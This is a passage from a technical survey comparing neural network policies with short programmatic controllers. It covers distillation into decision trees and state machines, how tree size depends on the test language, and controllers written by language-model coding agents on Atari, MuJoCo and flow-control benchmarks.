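Verma and colleagues also compared PROPEL with VIPER using regression trees as the student. On G-Track, the median lap time was 84 seconds with VIPER and 78 with PROPEL, about level with the network's 79. On E-Road, PROPEL reduced it from 88 seconds to 79, faster than the network. Trees were therefore adequate for those two tracks. On Aalborg, PROPEL was less than a second faster than VIPER and nine seconds slower than the network.

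Two classic tasks avoid the problem with crashes. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.6 | 97 | 67 | 96 | 65 | 97 |
| Pendulum | −876 | −133 | −436 | −188 | −394 | −139 |

PROPEL closed 95% of the gap for mountain-car programs, 82% for pendulum programs and 98% for trees on both tasks. The hand-written controllers were almost useless on these tasks, so they can't explain the result. In the three-bracket identity, most of the loss under NDPS and VIPER came from the teacher or the search, and little came from the surrogate class.

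This is good evidence that the teacher matters, although PROPEL also refits its student many more times than NDPS does. Giving NDPS the same number of fitting rounds, with its original network as the teacher, could separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of refitting.

### Adapting a plan to the student

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, adapt the teacher to a different kind of student, a program with memory. Their main example is a car leaving a tight parking space. The student is a *state machine*, which is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action and conditions for switching. One mode drives forward and left until the car is near the one in front, and another drives backward and right until it is near the one behind. The car alternates between these modes until it has room to leave, then a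 third mode straightens it out. The same three modes work in a tighter space, with more repetitions of the first two.

The teacher is a separate plan for each starting position, a fixed list of actions and how long each one lasts. Inala and colleagues compute these plans by numerical optimization, using the known physics of the car. For a plan $\tau$ and the current student $\pi$, the optimizer maximizes

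$$\lambda R(\tau)+\log p(\tau\mid\pi).$$

The first term rewards leaving the space safely, and the second favours plans the current student is likely to carry out. A car might leave the space by making five moves, each with a different steering angle, or by repeating the same two moves. Both plans can be equally safe, but only the repetitive one suits a small state machine. After each round of planning, the method fits the student to the new plans.

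In one two-round example, the teacher's plans earned the maximum reward of 0 from both starting positions in both rounds. The student's reward rose from −0.30 to −0.15 from one starting position and from −0.36 to −0.04 from the other. The second teacher performed no better than the first, but its plans were closer to what the student could do. The example is nearly a comparison of two equally good teachers for the same student, except that the student also had a second round of fitting.

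Inala and colleagues compared their state machines with networks trained by reinforcement learning, on the training tasks and on versions that needed more repetitions. They report that the networks did well on the training tasks but failed on the harder versions, while state machines with at most four modes solved all the benchmarks.

A later rerun of the parking task, in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, was less favourable. It trained 30 state machines and 15 DQN networks and tested each from 100 starting positions, in the original spaces and in tighter ones:

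| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The two perfect state machines show that the class contains a policy good enough for the test. Most of the other 28 also performed poorly in the training spaces, so adapting the teacher did not prevent the search from failing. Memory may not be essential, because according to the paper, a decision tree could produce the same manoeuvre if it received the car's previous action as an input.

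### Learning the program without a teacher

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, learn a program from reward alone, without a teacher. Their programming language resembles the one used for the racing programs, with "if" tests that choose between controllers. Finding a good program structure is hard because structures change in discrete steps, so there is no gradient from one to the next.

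The method gets around this by running all the allowed structures at once, up to a fixed depth. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as between a plain controller and another "if", the output is a weighted average of the alternatives. Training alternates between adjusting the constants and adjusting the weights, holding the other set fixed each time. At the end, the method keeps the most heavily weighted alternative at each choice and retrains the constants. Computation can grow exponentially with depth, which limits the method to fairly shallow programs.

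Qiu and Zhu report that their programs solved very hard tasks and performed better than leading reinforcement learning methods. This suggests that the 2018 search without a teacher failed because the search method was weak, although Qiu and Zhu used different tasks.

Some of their programs are larger than their written length suggests. In one maze, a four-legged robot has to reach one of three goals. The program has three branches, and the first mixes 95% of a skill called "up" with 5% of "left". Each skill is a separately trained neural network. The program also blends its branches smoothly, so several can be partly active at once. Someone verifying this controller would have to deal with the networks as well as the three branches, and a fair measure of its length would include both.

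### How training changed the comparison

The 2018 racing programs seemed to have another advantage, because they completed laps on tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed. Verma and colleagues saw this as a benefit of the restricted language. *Common Benchmarks* proposes a simpler explanation, that the programs coped better with unfamiliar bends because they drove more slowly.

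To test it, the authors retrained the networks with a different reward. If $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line, the reward at each step is

$$\beta v\cos\theta-|v\sin\theta|-v|d|.$$

The new reward uses $\beta=0.5$ instead of the original $\beta=1$. Suppose the car is 0.3 units off centre and points 15 degrees away from the track's direction. Each extra unit of speed then adds about 0.41 to the original reward but subtracts about 0.08 from the new one, so slowing down increases the new reward.

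| Track | Program (2018) | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:41 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:17 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
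| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

Most networks that learned their training track could also drive the new ones. Those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group. So a difference that had looked like a property of programs came at least partly from the reward used to train the networks. However, the figures for the original reward come from the 2018 study, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

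The 2019 results fit the same explanation. PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs on every training track, but when each was tested on a track it hadn't been trained on, the trees finished in only 5 of 20 cases and the programs in 10. Trees and programs also differ in ways other than speed, which could also explain the gap.

The programs were still more reliable. All three NDPS programs in the 2018 data finished the new tracks, while more than half of the cautious networks never learned their training track. The experiment also doesn't show whether a cautious network would be easier to copy. Using both kinds of network as teachers for NDPS and comparing the lap times would test that.

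*Common Benchmarks* found a similar confusion in Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid. Earlier work had trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where the networks did badly. But the programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the entire grid. Another network had the programs' limited view but used a kind of memory that is hard to train. A small network given the limited view and the robot's last action scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five tasks on the large grids, while the programs did so on two. On the fifth task, the network scored 0.04 and the programs 0.

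The paper also proposes a task on which programs should have a real advantage, a maze with wide corridors where following a wall is not enough. A language model wrote a program that searches the maze systematically and solved it at every size tested, while networks with memory scored about 0.1. But the program reads the full wall map and the goal's position, whereas the networks apparently sensed only nearby cells. The comparison therefore repeats the problem the paper found in Karel, and a fair version would give the networks the map too.

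## One controller written with different tests: how tree size depends on the language

Some tasks have a simple solution that no small tree can express. The easiest example to prove is *parity*, in which the controller receives $n$ random bits and earns a point if it correctly classifies the number of ones as odd or even. Each test in the tree reads one bit.

### A proof with twenty bits

Take a leaf whose path has skipped at least one bit. That bit is a one in half of the inputs that reach the leaf and a zero in the other half, and changing it changes the parity. Whatever answer the leaf gives is therefore right exactly half the time. Only a leaf that has read all $n$ bits can do better, and it serves just one of the $2^n$ possible inputs. If the tree has $k$ leaves of this kind, its error rate is at least

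$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{k}{2^n}\Big),$$

so a tree with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ needs

$$k\ \ge\ (1-2\varepsilon)\,2^n.$$

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 0.9 × 1,048,576, or about 944,000, leaves to compute the parity of 20 bits with an error rate of 5%. A program needs one loop that starts with the answer "even" and switches it each time it reads a 1.

The argument involves no teacher and no fitting algorithm. It covers every possible tree, so the entire shortfall of a smaller tree is in the first bracket of the identity. (The XOR problem that defeated CART is the parity of two bits, which takes only three tests.) Nor is the task intrinsically complex, since fairly small changes to the language remove the difficulty:

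| Language | Size for 20 bits |
|---|---|
| Tree that tests single bits, 5% error | about 944,000 leaves |
| Diagram that tests single bits and lets branches rejoin, no errors | 39 tests |
| Tree that compares the sum of the bits with a threshold, no errors | 20 tests |
| Program | one loop |

The diagram is small because it only needs to track the parity so far, which takes one test for the first bit and two for each of the other 19. In the third row, 20 thresholds separate the 21 possible sums.

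### Controllers that start as tables

Parity is an artificial task, but something similar happens with controllers for physical systems. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents the tool that produced the 68-test tree for 3D navigation. Its usual input is a controller from formal synthesis, so no network is involved.

A synthesis program divides the state space into a finite grid and finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever. In each of these states, it permits every action that is certain to lead to another of them. The result is a *permissive* controller, which may allow several actions in one state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a classical result that the most permissive safe controller is unique, if one exists, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The model of the system and the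 safety requirement therefore fully determine this controller, whereas a network's behaviour also depends on its training run.

The controller is a very large table. dtControl turns it into a tree by greedy splitting, much like CART, but continues until the tree reproduces the table exactly, so the safety guarantee still holds. It can make the tree smaller by allowing richer tests, such as "a weighted sum of the variables is at most 5", or by keeping only some of the safe actions in each state.

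### Cruise control with three kinds of test

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) uses a car following another car as its main example. The controller observes both speeds and the gap between the cars, and each second it may brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It must never let the gap become too small, whatever the car in front does. The synthesized table takes up 418 MB.

The worst case is that the front car brakes immediately and continues until it reaches its minimum speed. To decide whether accelerating is safe, one assumes that the following car accelerates for one second and then brakes as hard as it can, and calculates the gap once both cars are at minimum speed. With a minimum speed of −6 (the cars can reverse) and changes in speed of 2 per second, accelerating is safe when

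$$d+\tfrac14v_f^2+3v_f-\tfrac14v_o^2-5v_o\ \ge\ c.$$

$d$ is the gap, $v_o$ is the controlled car's speed, $v_f$ is the front car's speed, and $c$ is a constant that includes the required safety distance. When the controlled car is travelling at 10, the gap must be at least $c+20$ if the front car is also travelling at 10, and at least $c+75$ if the front car is standing still. A second formula of the same kind determines whether holding speed is safe. With these two tests and a few for cars at their minimum or maximum speed, the whole permissive controller fits in a tree of 11 nodes, five of them tests.

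Ashok and colleagues compare this with a 987-node tree of single-variable tests, but the two trees appear to use different speed limits. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2022) make a cleaner comparison in *Algebraically Explainable Controllers*, where they fit trees with three kinds of test to the same cruise controller and to 27 others. Their quadratic tests come from a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a flat boundary between two groups of points. They add the squares and products of the variables as inputs, so the boundary can curve in the original variables. They then drop terms and round coefficients wherever this leaves the decisions unchanged.

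The table gives the size of the smallest tree found in each case, counting both tests and leaves. The last column is a lower limit on the size of any tree, whatever its tests, because a tree needs at least one leaf for each distinct set of permitted actions.

| Controller | States | Single-variable tests | Linear tests | Quadratic tests | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 320,523 | 869 | 363 | 11 | 9 |
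| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 107 | 49 | 49 |
| Cart-pole | 271 | 253 | 183 | 169 | 169 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,339 | 3,769 | 3,787 | 475 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 915,877 | 916,685 | 602,335 | 31 |

A better search might shrink the 869-node cruise tree, but no tree of single-variable tests could represent the exact permissive controller with close to 11 nodes. Each leaf in such a tree covers a box of states. Suppose accelerating requires a gap of at least 40 at one pair of speeds and at least 60 at another. A leaf containing both borderline states would also contain the second pair of speeds with a gap of 59, where accelerating is unsafe. Each different minimum gap therefore needs its own leaf. Speeds in this model are even numbers from −6 to 20, and the formula gives about 80 different minimum gaps for them, so the tree needs at least about 80 leaves, or about 160 nodes.

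The search still made a large difference. With the same quadratic tests, the cruise tree had from 11 to 353 nodes, depending on how the algorithm scored candidate splits and how strongly it preferred simple tests. In the aircraft row, the algorithm found a linear tree that was larger than the single-variable tree. This is a search failure, because a single-variable test is a special case of a linear one, so the best linear tree cannot be larger than the best single-variable tree.

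### Letting branches rejoin

*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) keeps single-variable tests but lets different branches lead to the same later test, as in the parity diagram. This reduces the ten-room controller from 8,648 tests to 344, because much of the tree consisted of copies of the same subtrees. A version of the cruise controller only shrinks from 493 tests to 476, which makes sense if the difficulty there is the curved boundary. Over 25 controllers, the diagrams average 16% fewer tests than the trees.

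The ten-room controller is very large only as a tree of single-variable tests. The aircraft controller stays large with all three kinds of test. That could be because none of these tests suits it, because the greedy search finds poor trees, or because the table is needlessly complicated. The synthesis had already fixed one action per state for the aircraft, so dtControl could not look for a simpler choice of actions.

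### Freedom to choose a safe action

For most of the other controllers, several actions are safe in many states, and dtControl can choose among them. In 2020, Ashok and colleagues introduced a method that makes this choice while building the tree. At each node, it counts how many states permit each action and assigns each state the most common of its permitted actions. It then picks a test that separates the assigned actions well and repeats the count on each side. Large regions can then share a frequent action, and each region may need only one leaf.

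They compared this with keeping every safe action and with picking a safe action at random for each state. All the trees below use single-variable tests, and the numbers include leaves:

| Controller | Every safe action | Random safe action | Most common safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 253 | 531 | 11 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 17,297 | 42,155 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 6,347 | 454,587 | 229 |
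| Cruise control | 987 | 382,737 | 3 |
| Truck with trailer | 338,389 | No result in three hours | 43,195 |

Every controller in a given row is safe in the same model, yet the cruise trees range from 3 nodes to 382,737. Richer tests would not make the random controller small. In most cruise states all three actions are safe, and recording a random choice among three actions takes about 1.6 bits. Over a few hundred thousand states, nearly every controller made this way takes hundreds of thousands of bits in any language. As with the optimal teachers that differed only in their ties, the complexity comes entirely from choices between equally good actions.

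This teacher effect doesn't show that trained networks make such arbitrary choices, and a student doesn't have to copy all of them. For example, if the reward covers only safety, VIPER gives no weight to states where every action is safe, but it still gives weight to states where only some actions are.

The three-node cruise tree also shows how much depends on the reward. It makes the car brake until it reaches minimum speed, which is safe but useless for travel. Always taking the largest safe acceleration would keep the car close to the one in front, but an exact tree for that rule faces the same 80-leaf limit because it has to represent exactly when accelerating is safe. A tree that kept the car slightly farther back could be smaller, but dtControl's exact trees don't measure that trade-off.

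The ten-room controller loses less, since its task is only to keep all the temperatures within a range. Two of the rooms have heaters, and the seven-node tree amounts to two thermostats, each turning on one heater when a particular room is at or below 20.625 degrees. The other eight rooms need no sensors. Even this tree has to repeat the second thermostat's test in both branches of the first. A single tree for ten independent thermostats would need 1,023 tests.

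Freedom to choose among permitted actions does not always produce a small tree. A better scoring rule in dtControl 2.0 cut the truck's tree from about 43,000 nodes to 31,499, which is still very large. Ashok and colleagues also warn that choosing freely preserves safety but not necessarily progress towards a goal. For example, a permissive controller may allow a robot to wait in some state because it can still reach its goal afterwards. If the tree always selects waiting in that state, the robot never reaches the goal.

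### What richer tests cost

If the tests and the physics are both linear, a verifier still has only linear inequalities to solve, although inequalities with several variables can take more work. Quadratic tests add quadratic inequalities, which are generally much harder to solve. A tree with fewer nodes can therefore take longer to verify.

dtControl avoids most of this cost because the table is already proven safe. It only has to run every state through the finished tree and compare the actions. An engineer who distils a network has no such table and would have to verify the quadratic tree directly.

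Rounding errors are another problem. Jüngermann and colleagues sometimes obtained tests in which one coefficient was around 10¹⁸ and others were below 10, so ordinary computer arithmetic could lose the smaller terms. When this happened, they retrained the test and, if necessary, forced the coefficients into a narrower range.

Linear tests can also become hard to read. Some in the 49-node heating tree have as many as 35 terms, so the tree's 24 tests may contain up to 840 coefficients. The single-variable tree has 360 times as many tests, but each has only one threshold, so its 8,648 thresholds are only about ten times as many numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid linear tests partly because they are harder to interpret. In their early experiments, linear tests also left fewer subtrees to share, which made the diagrams larger.

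### Does the formula hide the complexity?

In dtControl 2.0, a person who knows the physics can supply the formula for a test. One can object that this moves the complexity from the tree into the language. In the extreme case, a language could include a built-in test called "accelerating is safe here", defined by a table with 320,523 entries. The tree would be tiny only because the test's definition would contain the entire controller.

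The remedy is to count the formula as part of the controller's length. For cruise control, each quadratic test has five coefficients and a constant. At 32 bits per number, which is more than values like 3 and 5 need, the two tests take 384 bits, and the rest of the 11-node tree adds about 40. A single-variable test takes about 8 bits and a leaf about 2.3, so the 869-node tree takes about 4,500 bits. (Both totals leave out the shape of the tree.) The quadratic tree is about a tenth of the length, a much smaller difference than the 79-fold difference in nodes.

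Jüngermann and colleagues' result also weakens the objection, because their program recovered the hand-derived test from the table without being given the formula. Only the constant differed slightly. They chose quadratic tests because they knew the equations of motion are quadratic, but they used the same kind of test for all 28 controllers. Trees with quadratic tests reached the lower limit for 10 of the controllers, compared with 2 for trees with linear tests.

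Their attempt to derive the formula automatically from general laws of motion suggests what an expert contributes. They started with eight equations relating distance, speed, acceleration and time, and nine quantities from the model, and combined them in every possible way. The first round produced 3,604 expressions, and they estimated that the second would produce about 10¹⁸. Reaching the formula takes about seven rounds. The formula is short and adds little to the controller's length, but it is hard to find without an expert or the table of safe actions.

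## Controllers written by coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have learned a good deal of physics and control engineering, so they can often propose a suitable formula without an expert's help. Researchers now use them as coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, to write whole controllers. The agent receives a description of the observations and actions and writes a policy as code. It runs the program, reads the scores and a record of what went wrong, edits the code and tries again. The finished program runs without the language model.

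This is a form of direct search, since there is no network to copy and the search keeps the program with the highest return. Genetic programming also edits programs and keeps the best ones, but its edits are random. If the record shows that the paddle keeps arriving late, a language model can add code to predict the ball's path.

### Breakout, from 387 points to the maximum

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, wanted cheap scripts for testing game software and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for an Atari Breakout player without a neural network. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and the maximum score is 864. The agent first worked out where the game's memory stores the positions of the ball and paddle. Its program then improved in four steps:

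| Score | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 387 | Predicts where the ball will land, including bounces off the side walls, and moves the paddle there |
| 507 | After 1,024 steps without a point, aims up to 12 pixels to one side |
| 839 | Looks only three steps ahead when the ball is low and fast |
| 864 | Late in the game, stops aiming to one side as the ball gets close, and allows for a one-step delay in the paddle |

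At 387 points, the program was still returning the ball, but in a repeating path that hit no more bricks, so more accurate returns would not have helped. The agent found the cause in a video and a log of the last few dozen steps, and the sideways aim broke the cycle.

The final program scored 864, the maximum possible score, in each of three test games, so the first bracket of the identity is zero for Python programs of this length. The agent later replaced the memory readings with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen, and this version also reached 864. It needed only 14,504 game steps of its own, but Weng points out that it inherited its strategy from the earlier version.

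The agent also wrote controllers for simulated robots. Its first program for Ant, a robot with four legs and eight motors, moved the joints in a fixed rhythm, with each motor pushing its joint towards a target angle, and scored 2,292. Steering corrections and a more detailed rhythm raised this to 3,162. The agent then added planning. At every step, the program tests dozens of small random changes to its next few actions in a copy of the physics simulator. It then picks the best sequence and carries out the first action. This version averaged 6,006 over five runs. A similar program for the running robot HalfCheetah averaged 11,837. Weng describes both scores as typical of deep reinforcement learning.

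To check whether these were lucky cases, Weng ran the agent unattended on 57 Atari games, three times with memory readings and three times with images, or 342 searches in all. Scores are scaled so that a human player's is 1. After about a million game steps, the median score from images was 0.32, well above PPO's at that point. After 9.7 million steps it was 0.81, while two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. PPO was much stronger on six games, including Atlantis and Road Runner. The comparison counts game steps but not the computation used to run the language model.

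Montezuma's Revenge, which has long routes and rare rewards, shows a limit of the approach. The best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 action sequences without reacting to the game. Weng thinks such games need programs that can search and recover from failures, and doubts that code without a neural network could ever recognize objects in ordinary photographs. The post does not give the final programs' lengths. Weng considers line counts a poor guide to complexity because a well-organized 500-line program may be easier to maintain than a tangled 80-line one.

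### Twenty-seven tasks against PPO

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, made a broader comparison on 27 standard tasks, which they call PDBench. Ten language models each started from the same weak programs and tried to improve them. The table gives normalised returns, where 0 and 1 are fixed scores for each task, such as −1,000 and 12,000 points for HalfCheetah:

| Tasks | Best language model's programs | PPO networks |
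|---|---|---|
| 11 with discrete actions | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| 16 with continuous actions | 0.633 | 0.603 |
| All 27 | 0.728 | 0.656 |

The starting programs averaged 0.204. Five of the ten language models beat PPO overall, and three beat it on the continuous tasks.

PPO was a modest baseline here. Zheng and colleagues trained it once per task, with one random seed, for at most a million steps, and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. More training can change the result. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested programs against PPO on six Atari games. The programs won on all six when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps, but on only three when it had trained for 20 million. The PDBench result therefore shows that programs can compete with lightly trained networks, not that they are close to optimal. On the continuous tasks, the PDBench programs averaged 0.37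 below the upper reference scores.

*Program Distillation* transfers a language model's general knowledge of how to solve control problems. The title is misleading for readers used to the ordinary meaning of distillation, because no control network takes part and the student does not learn to match a teacher's actions. To measure the effect of the model's knowledge, Zheng and colleagues kept one language model in charge of the experiments and varied the one that proposed the programs. Overall scores were 0.718 and 0.705 with the two stronger proposers, and 0.642 and 0.646 with the two weaker ones. A language model can also control a system directly, but very slowly. One took more than nine hours to keep a cart-pole upright for the full 500 steps.

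Most of the improvement came from changes to the programs' structure. Zheng and colleagues counted an edit as structural if it changed the code that remained after all numbers were removed. About half the edits changed only numbers. Both kinds succeeded about a third of the time, but a successful structural edit typically contributed 9.3% of a run's total improvement, compared with 1.4% for a successful numeric edit. The first successful edit contributed 69% on average, partly because the starting programs were poor and early edits had the most room for improvement.

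*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks where a simple type of controller already works, 61% of the best agent's edits to numbers set a new best score, compared with 38% of its structural edits. The two findings are compatible, because many small improvements can add up to less than one large one.

### Where the programs lost

In some cases where a program lost to a network, a good program existed but the search had not found it. A different agent or a little extra information was enough to produce one.

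The programs of Ahmed and colleagues lost to the longer-trained PPO on three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Weng's Breakout program reached the maximum score, and a Pong program from the same project reached the maximum of 21 in its test game. Python was therefore adequate for both games.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave a language model the code for the observations, actions and reward, but not the rules for how the state changes. The model wrote ten programs in each round, and the best one went into the next prompt. The resulting programs matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method on 15 of 19 tasks.

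All four losses were on MuJoCo robots: Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and the inverted pendulum. For each robot, the language model wrote a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further a joint is from its target, and then adjusted only its numbers. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that language models struggle with motor torques. The programs did well on robot-arm tasks, where an action specifies how far to move the hand. The loss on the inverted pendulum, at least, was a failure of the search, because a program in *Code to Control* kept the pendulum upright for all 1,000 steps.

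The same study also tested NoiseWorld, a set of random 10×10 grids with several types of cell whose effects the language model has to discover. On two of the five grids, the goal gives a reward only if the controller has first visited two special cells in the right order. Neither the program search nor the network training found this sequence. When the researchers told the language model about the two cells, it wrote a program that visited them and collected the reward. The task had a simple solution, so the failure of two very different search methods didn't show that it was intrinsically complex.

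Wang and colleagues gave four coding agents 128 practice runs on each of 16 tasks. On BipedalWalker, where the program controls a two-legged robot, one agent's program scored 249 and the other three scored below zero. On three grid tasks with locked doors, two agents scored above 0.9 and the other two scored 0. All four wrote Python, which could express the high-scoring programs, so the low scores were again search failures.

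Results on two MuJoCo robots vary even more between studies:

| Robot | Best agent of Wang and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues | Weng, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 606 | 3,959 | 11,837 |
| Ant | 990 | 1,004 | 6,006 |

Ant earns about one point for every step it stays upright, so a robot that stands still for a full run of 1,000 steps scores close to 1,000. The first two Ant programs may do little more than stand still. Ahmed and colleagues report the same problem with other robots. Their Hopper and Walker2d programs moved only 1.46 and 3.12 metres in 1,000 steps, and their Humanoid program drifted backwards. For these robots, they compared their programs with planning methods and one method that learns from recorded data, but not with PPO or SAC.

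Hopper and Walker2d probably have better short policies than these, since random search has found linear policies that perform about as well as reinforcement learning on MuJoCo robots. A linear policy for Hopper needs only 33 coefficients, one for each pairing of its 11 inputs with its three motors. Humanoid is more likely to need a long policy, but the only evidence so far is that one search did badly on it.

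The programs have had some of their best results in controlling fluid flow. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) covers 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The agents could use as many simulation steps as the neural networks had used for training. Compared with the best of three neural methods on each task, the programs did better on eight tasks, tied on two and did worse on three.

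Their clearest win was in a turbulent channel, where the program cut drag by almost 40% and the best network by about 30%. The program measures the flow along the wall, $u$, and the flow towards or away from it, $v$, at many points on both walls. It rescales each measurement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and computes

$$s=0.211\,\hat u-0.264\,\hat v$$

at each point. It then averages each value with its neighbours, subtracts the mean for that wall, and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3. When Garnier and colleagues removed the rescaling, nearly all of the benefit disappeared.

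One of the losses was on the cylinder with jets, where the program scored −0.12 and a SAC network scored 0.00. When the researchers then gave the agent much more information about the flow, its best program scored only −0.33. A controller can always ignore extra information, so the lower score must have come from the agent's search.

### What counts towards the length

If a coding agent writes a near-optimal program, its length is an upper bound on the near-optimal description length, provided that length includes everything the program needs to run.

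| What the program uses | Example | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the code | The coefficients of the channel-flow rule | Yes, to the precision the program needs |
| A general library | Python's mathematical functions | Not separately, if every policy in the comparison may use it |
| A file about this particular task | The description of Ant's body that the planner loads | Yes |
| Processed inputs | Ball positions that a separate tool extracts from the screen | Not separately, if every policy receives them |
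| The language model | The one that wrote the program | Only if the program calls it while running |

Numbers can take up more space than the code. For continuous control, Ahmed and colleagues ask the language model for a list of features $\phi$, such as the robot's posture or a sine wave that keeps time, and an automatic search fits a matrix $W$ that turns them into motor commands:

$$\text{action}=\operatorname{clip}\big(W\phi(\text{observation},\text{time})\big)$$

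"Clip" keeps each command within the motor's limits. With 20 features, the matrix for HalfCheetah's six motors would have 120 entries. The program also rescales each feature with a stored mean and variance, which adds 40 numbers. At 32 bits each, the 160 numbers take 5,120 bits, even if the code for the features is very short. A PPO network of the size used in PDBench would have about 5,700 weights for this robot, which take roughly 180,000 bits at the same precision.

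A program's printed form may not show all such numbers. Garnier and colleagues print their cylinder-jet controller as six lines of pseudocode, but one of its constants is a learned vector with an entry for every sensor reading. By contrast, the exact coefficients in the channel-flow rule are 108/512 and 135/512, which take about 10 bits each. Wang and colleagues count the functions, branches and loops in their programs, but not the data files or learned weights.

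The lengths of the Ant and HalfCheetah planners are harder to measure because the planners use a physics simulator. If the language already includes MuJoCo, the length covers only the robot description and the code that tries out actions; otherwise, it also covers the simulator. Either length is a valid upper limit, but only for the language in which it was measured.

Planners also use far more computing time per action. One intermediate version of the Ant program compared 48 plans of eight steps each, simulating 384 steps for every real one. With no time limit, any task with a short simulator and a finite number of possible plans has a short optimal policy, which is to simulate every plan and follow the best. The planners are therefore weak evidence of how long a policy needs to be when it has to act within a few thousand operations. The HalfCheetah program of Ahmed and colleagues is better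 evidence because it computes each action directly, although it scores only a third as much.

Planning can still make a program much shorter on a small problem. For the NoiseWorld grids, the language model wrote programs that run a planning algorithm such as value iteration at every step, using the grid layout from the observation and estimates of what each cell type does. A lookup table of actions would need about 200 bits for each 10×10 grid. The planner can handle any number of grids without getting longer, provided its estimates are accurate for those grids.

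The language model's weights do not count as part of the policy, because the finished program does not use them. They affect only how easy the program is to find. If the language model chose every action itself, as in the nine-hour cart-pole run, all its weights would count.

### Memorised solutions

One objection to these results is that the language model may have seen solutions to standard tasks during training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found an example in Point Maze, where a controller rolls a ball through a maze. The model had no internet access but reproduced the layout of the standard maze from its public documentation. When they switched to a new maze, the model's programs still matched the best reinforcement learning method. The model also solved three of the random NoiseWorld grids in the first round, and those grids could not have been in its training data.

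Memorisation does not affect the upper limit. Even if the agent had copied the entire Breakout program from a website, the program would have the same length and still score 864. Any memorised facts in the program count towards its length. A memorised layout of 10 by 9 cells, each either wall or open floor, adds at most 90 bits.

Memorisation does weaken predictions about new tasks. People have published solutions to the standard benchmarks for years, and a task without published solutions may be much harder for a coding agent even if it has an equally short solution. The benchmarks may also be easier than average to control with short programs, since many began as simple teaching examples.

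A program can also memorise the test. The Montezuma program replays a route for one starting condition, so its length is an upper limit only for the game with that start and a return of 400 points. PDBench tries to prevent memorisation by testing on new random seeds and banning tables of actions indexed by seed. It also bans imported libraries and pretrained weights, which makes its programs easier to measure than most.

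### Which programs could a solver check?

All six studies test their programs by running them, and none formally proves anything about them. Some of the programs look small enough for a solver to verify. The Pong program of Ahmed and colleagues estimates the ball's height five steps ahead, moves the paddle towards it, and stays still when the paddle is within four pixels. It uses only a few additions and comparisons, much like the 31-node tree that Bastani and colleagues verified in toy Pong. But a solver could not prove that this program never misses, because it missed three times even in its best game, which it won by 18 points in a game to 21.

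Many of the programs in *EvoPolicyGym* are also simple. On tasks that mainly require tuning a controller, the best agent's programs averaged about nine branches and half a loop. On tasks that require planning or reading images, they averaged 68 branches and 13 loops. If the branches were independent, 68 of them would allow about $3\times10^{20}$ paths through the code before counting loop repetitions, so a solver would need to avoid checking each path separately. The Ant planner would be harder still to verify, because a proof would have to cover the random sampling and physics simulator inside the controller.

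Several flow controllers have no loops that depend on the data. One controls the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, by choosing among three actions with two tests:

```
if x > −6.08            then action 2
else if x + 0.77·x' > −5.83   then action 0
else                         action 2
```

Here $x$ is one of the system's variables, $x'$ is its rate of change, and the controller keeps each choice for two steps. The aim is to keep $x$ below zero. The rule is easy to encode, but the Lorenz equations multiply variables together, so a solver for linear inequalities would not be enough.

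The program for mixing a fluid is even simpler. It alternates between two wall movements every 42 steps and takes no measurements. One simulation is enough to find out what it does from a known starting state, but the program cannot adjust if the fluid starts in a different state.

The main obstacle to proving anything about drag in the turbulent channel is the physics. The controller takes only nine lines of pseudocode, but a proof would have to cover how all 266,240 grid points in the simulated flow interact.

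## Estimating how many bits a good policy needs

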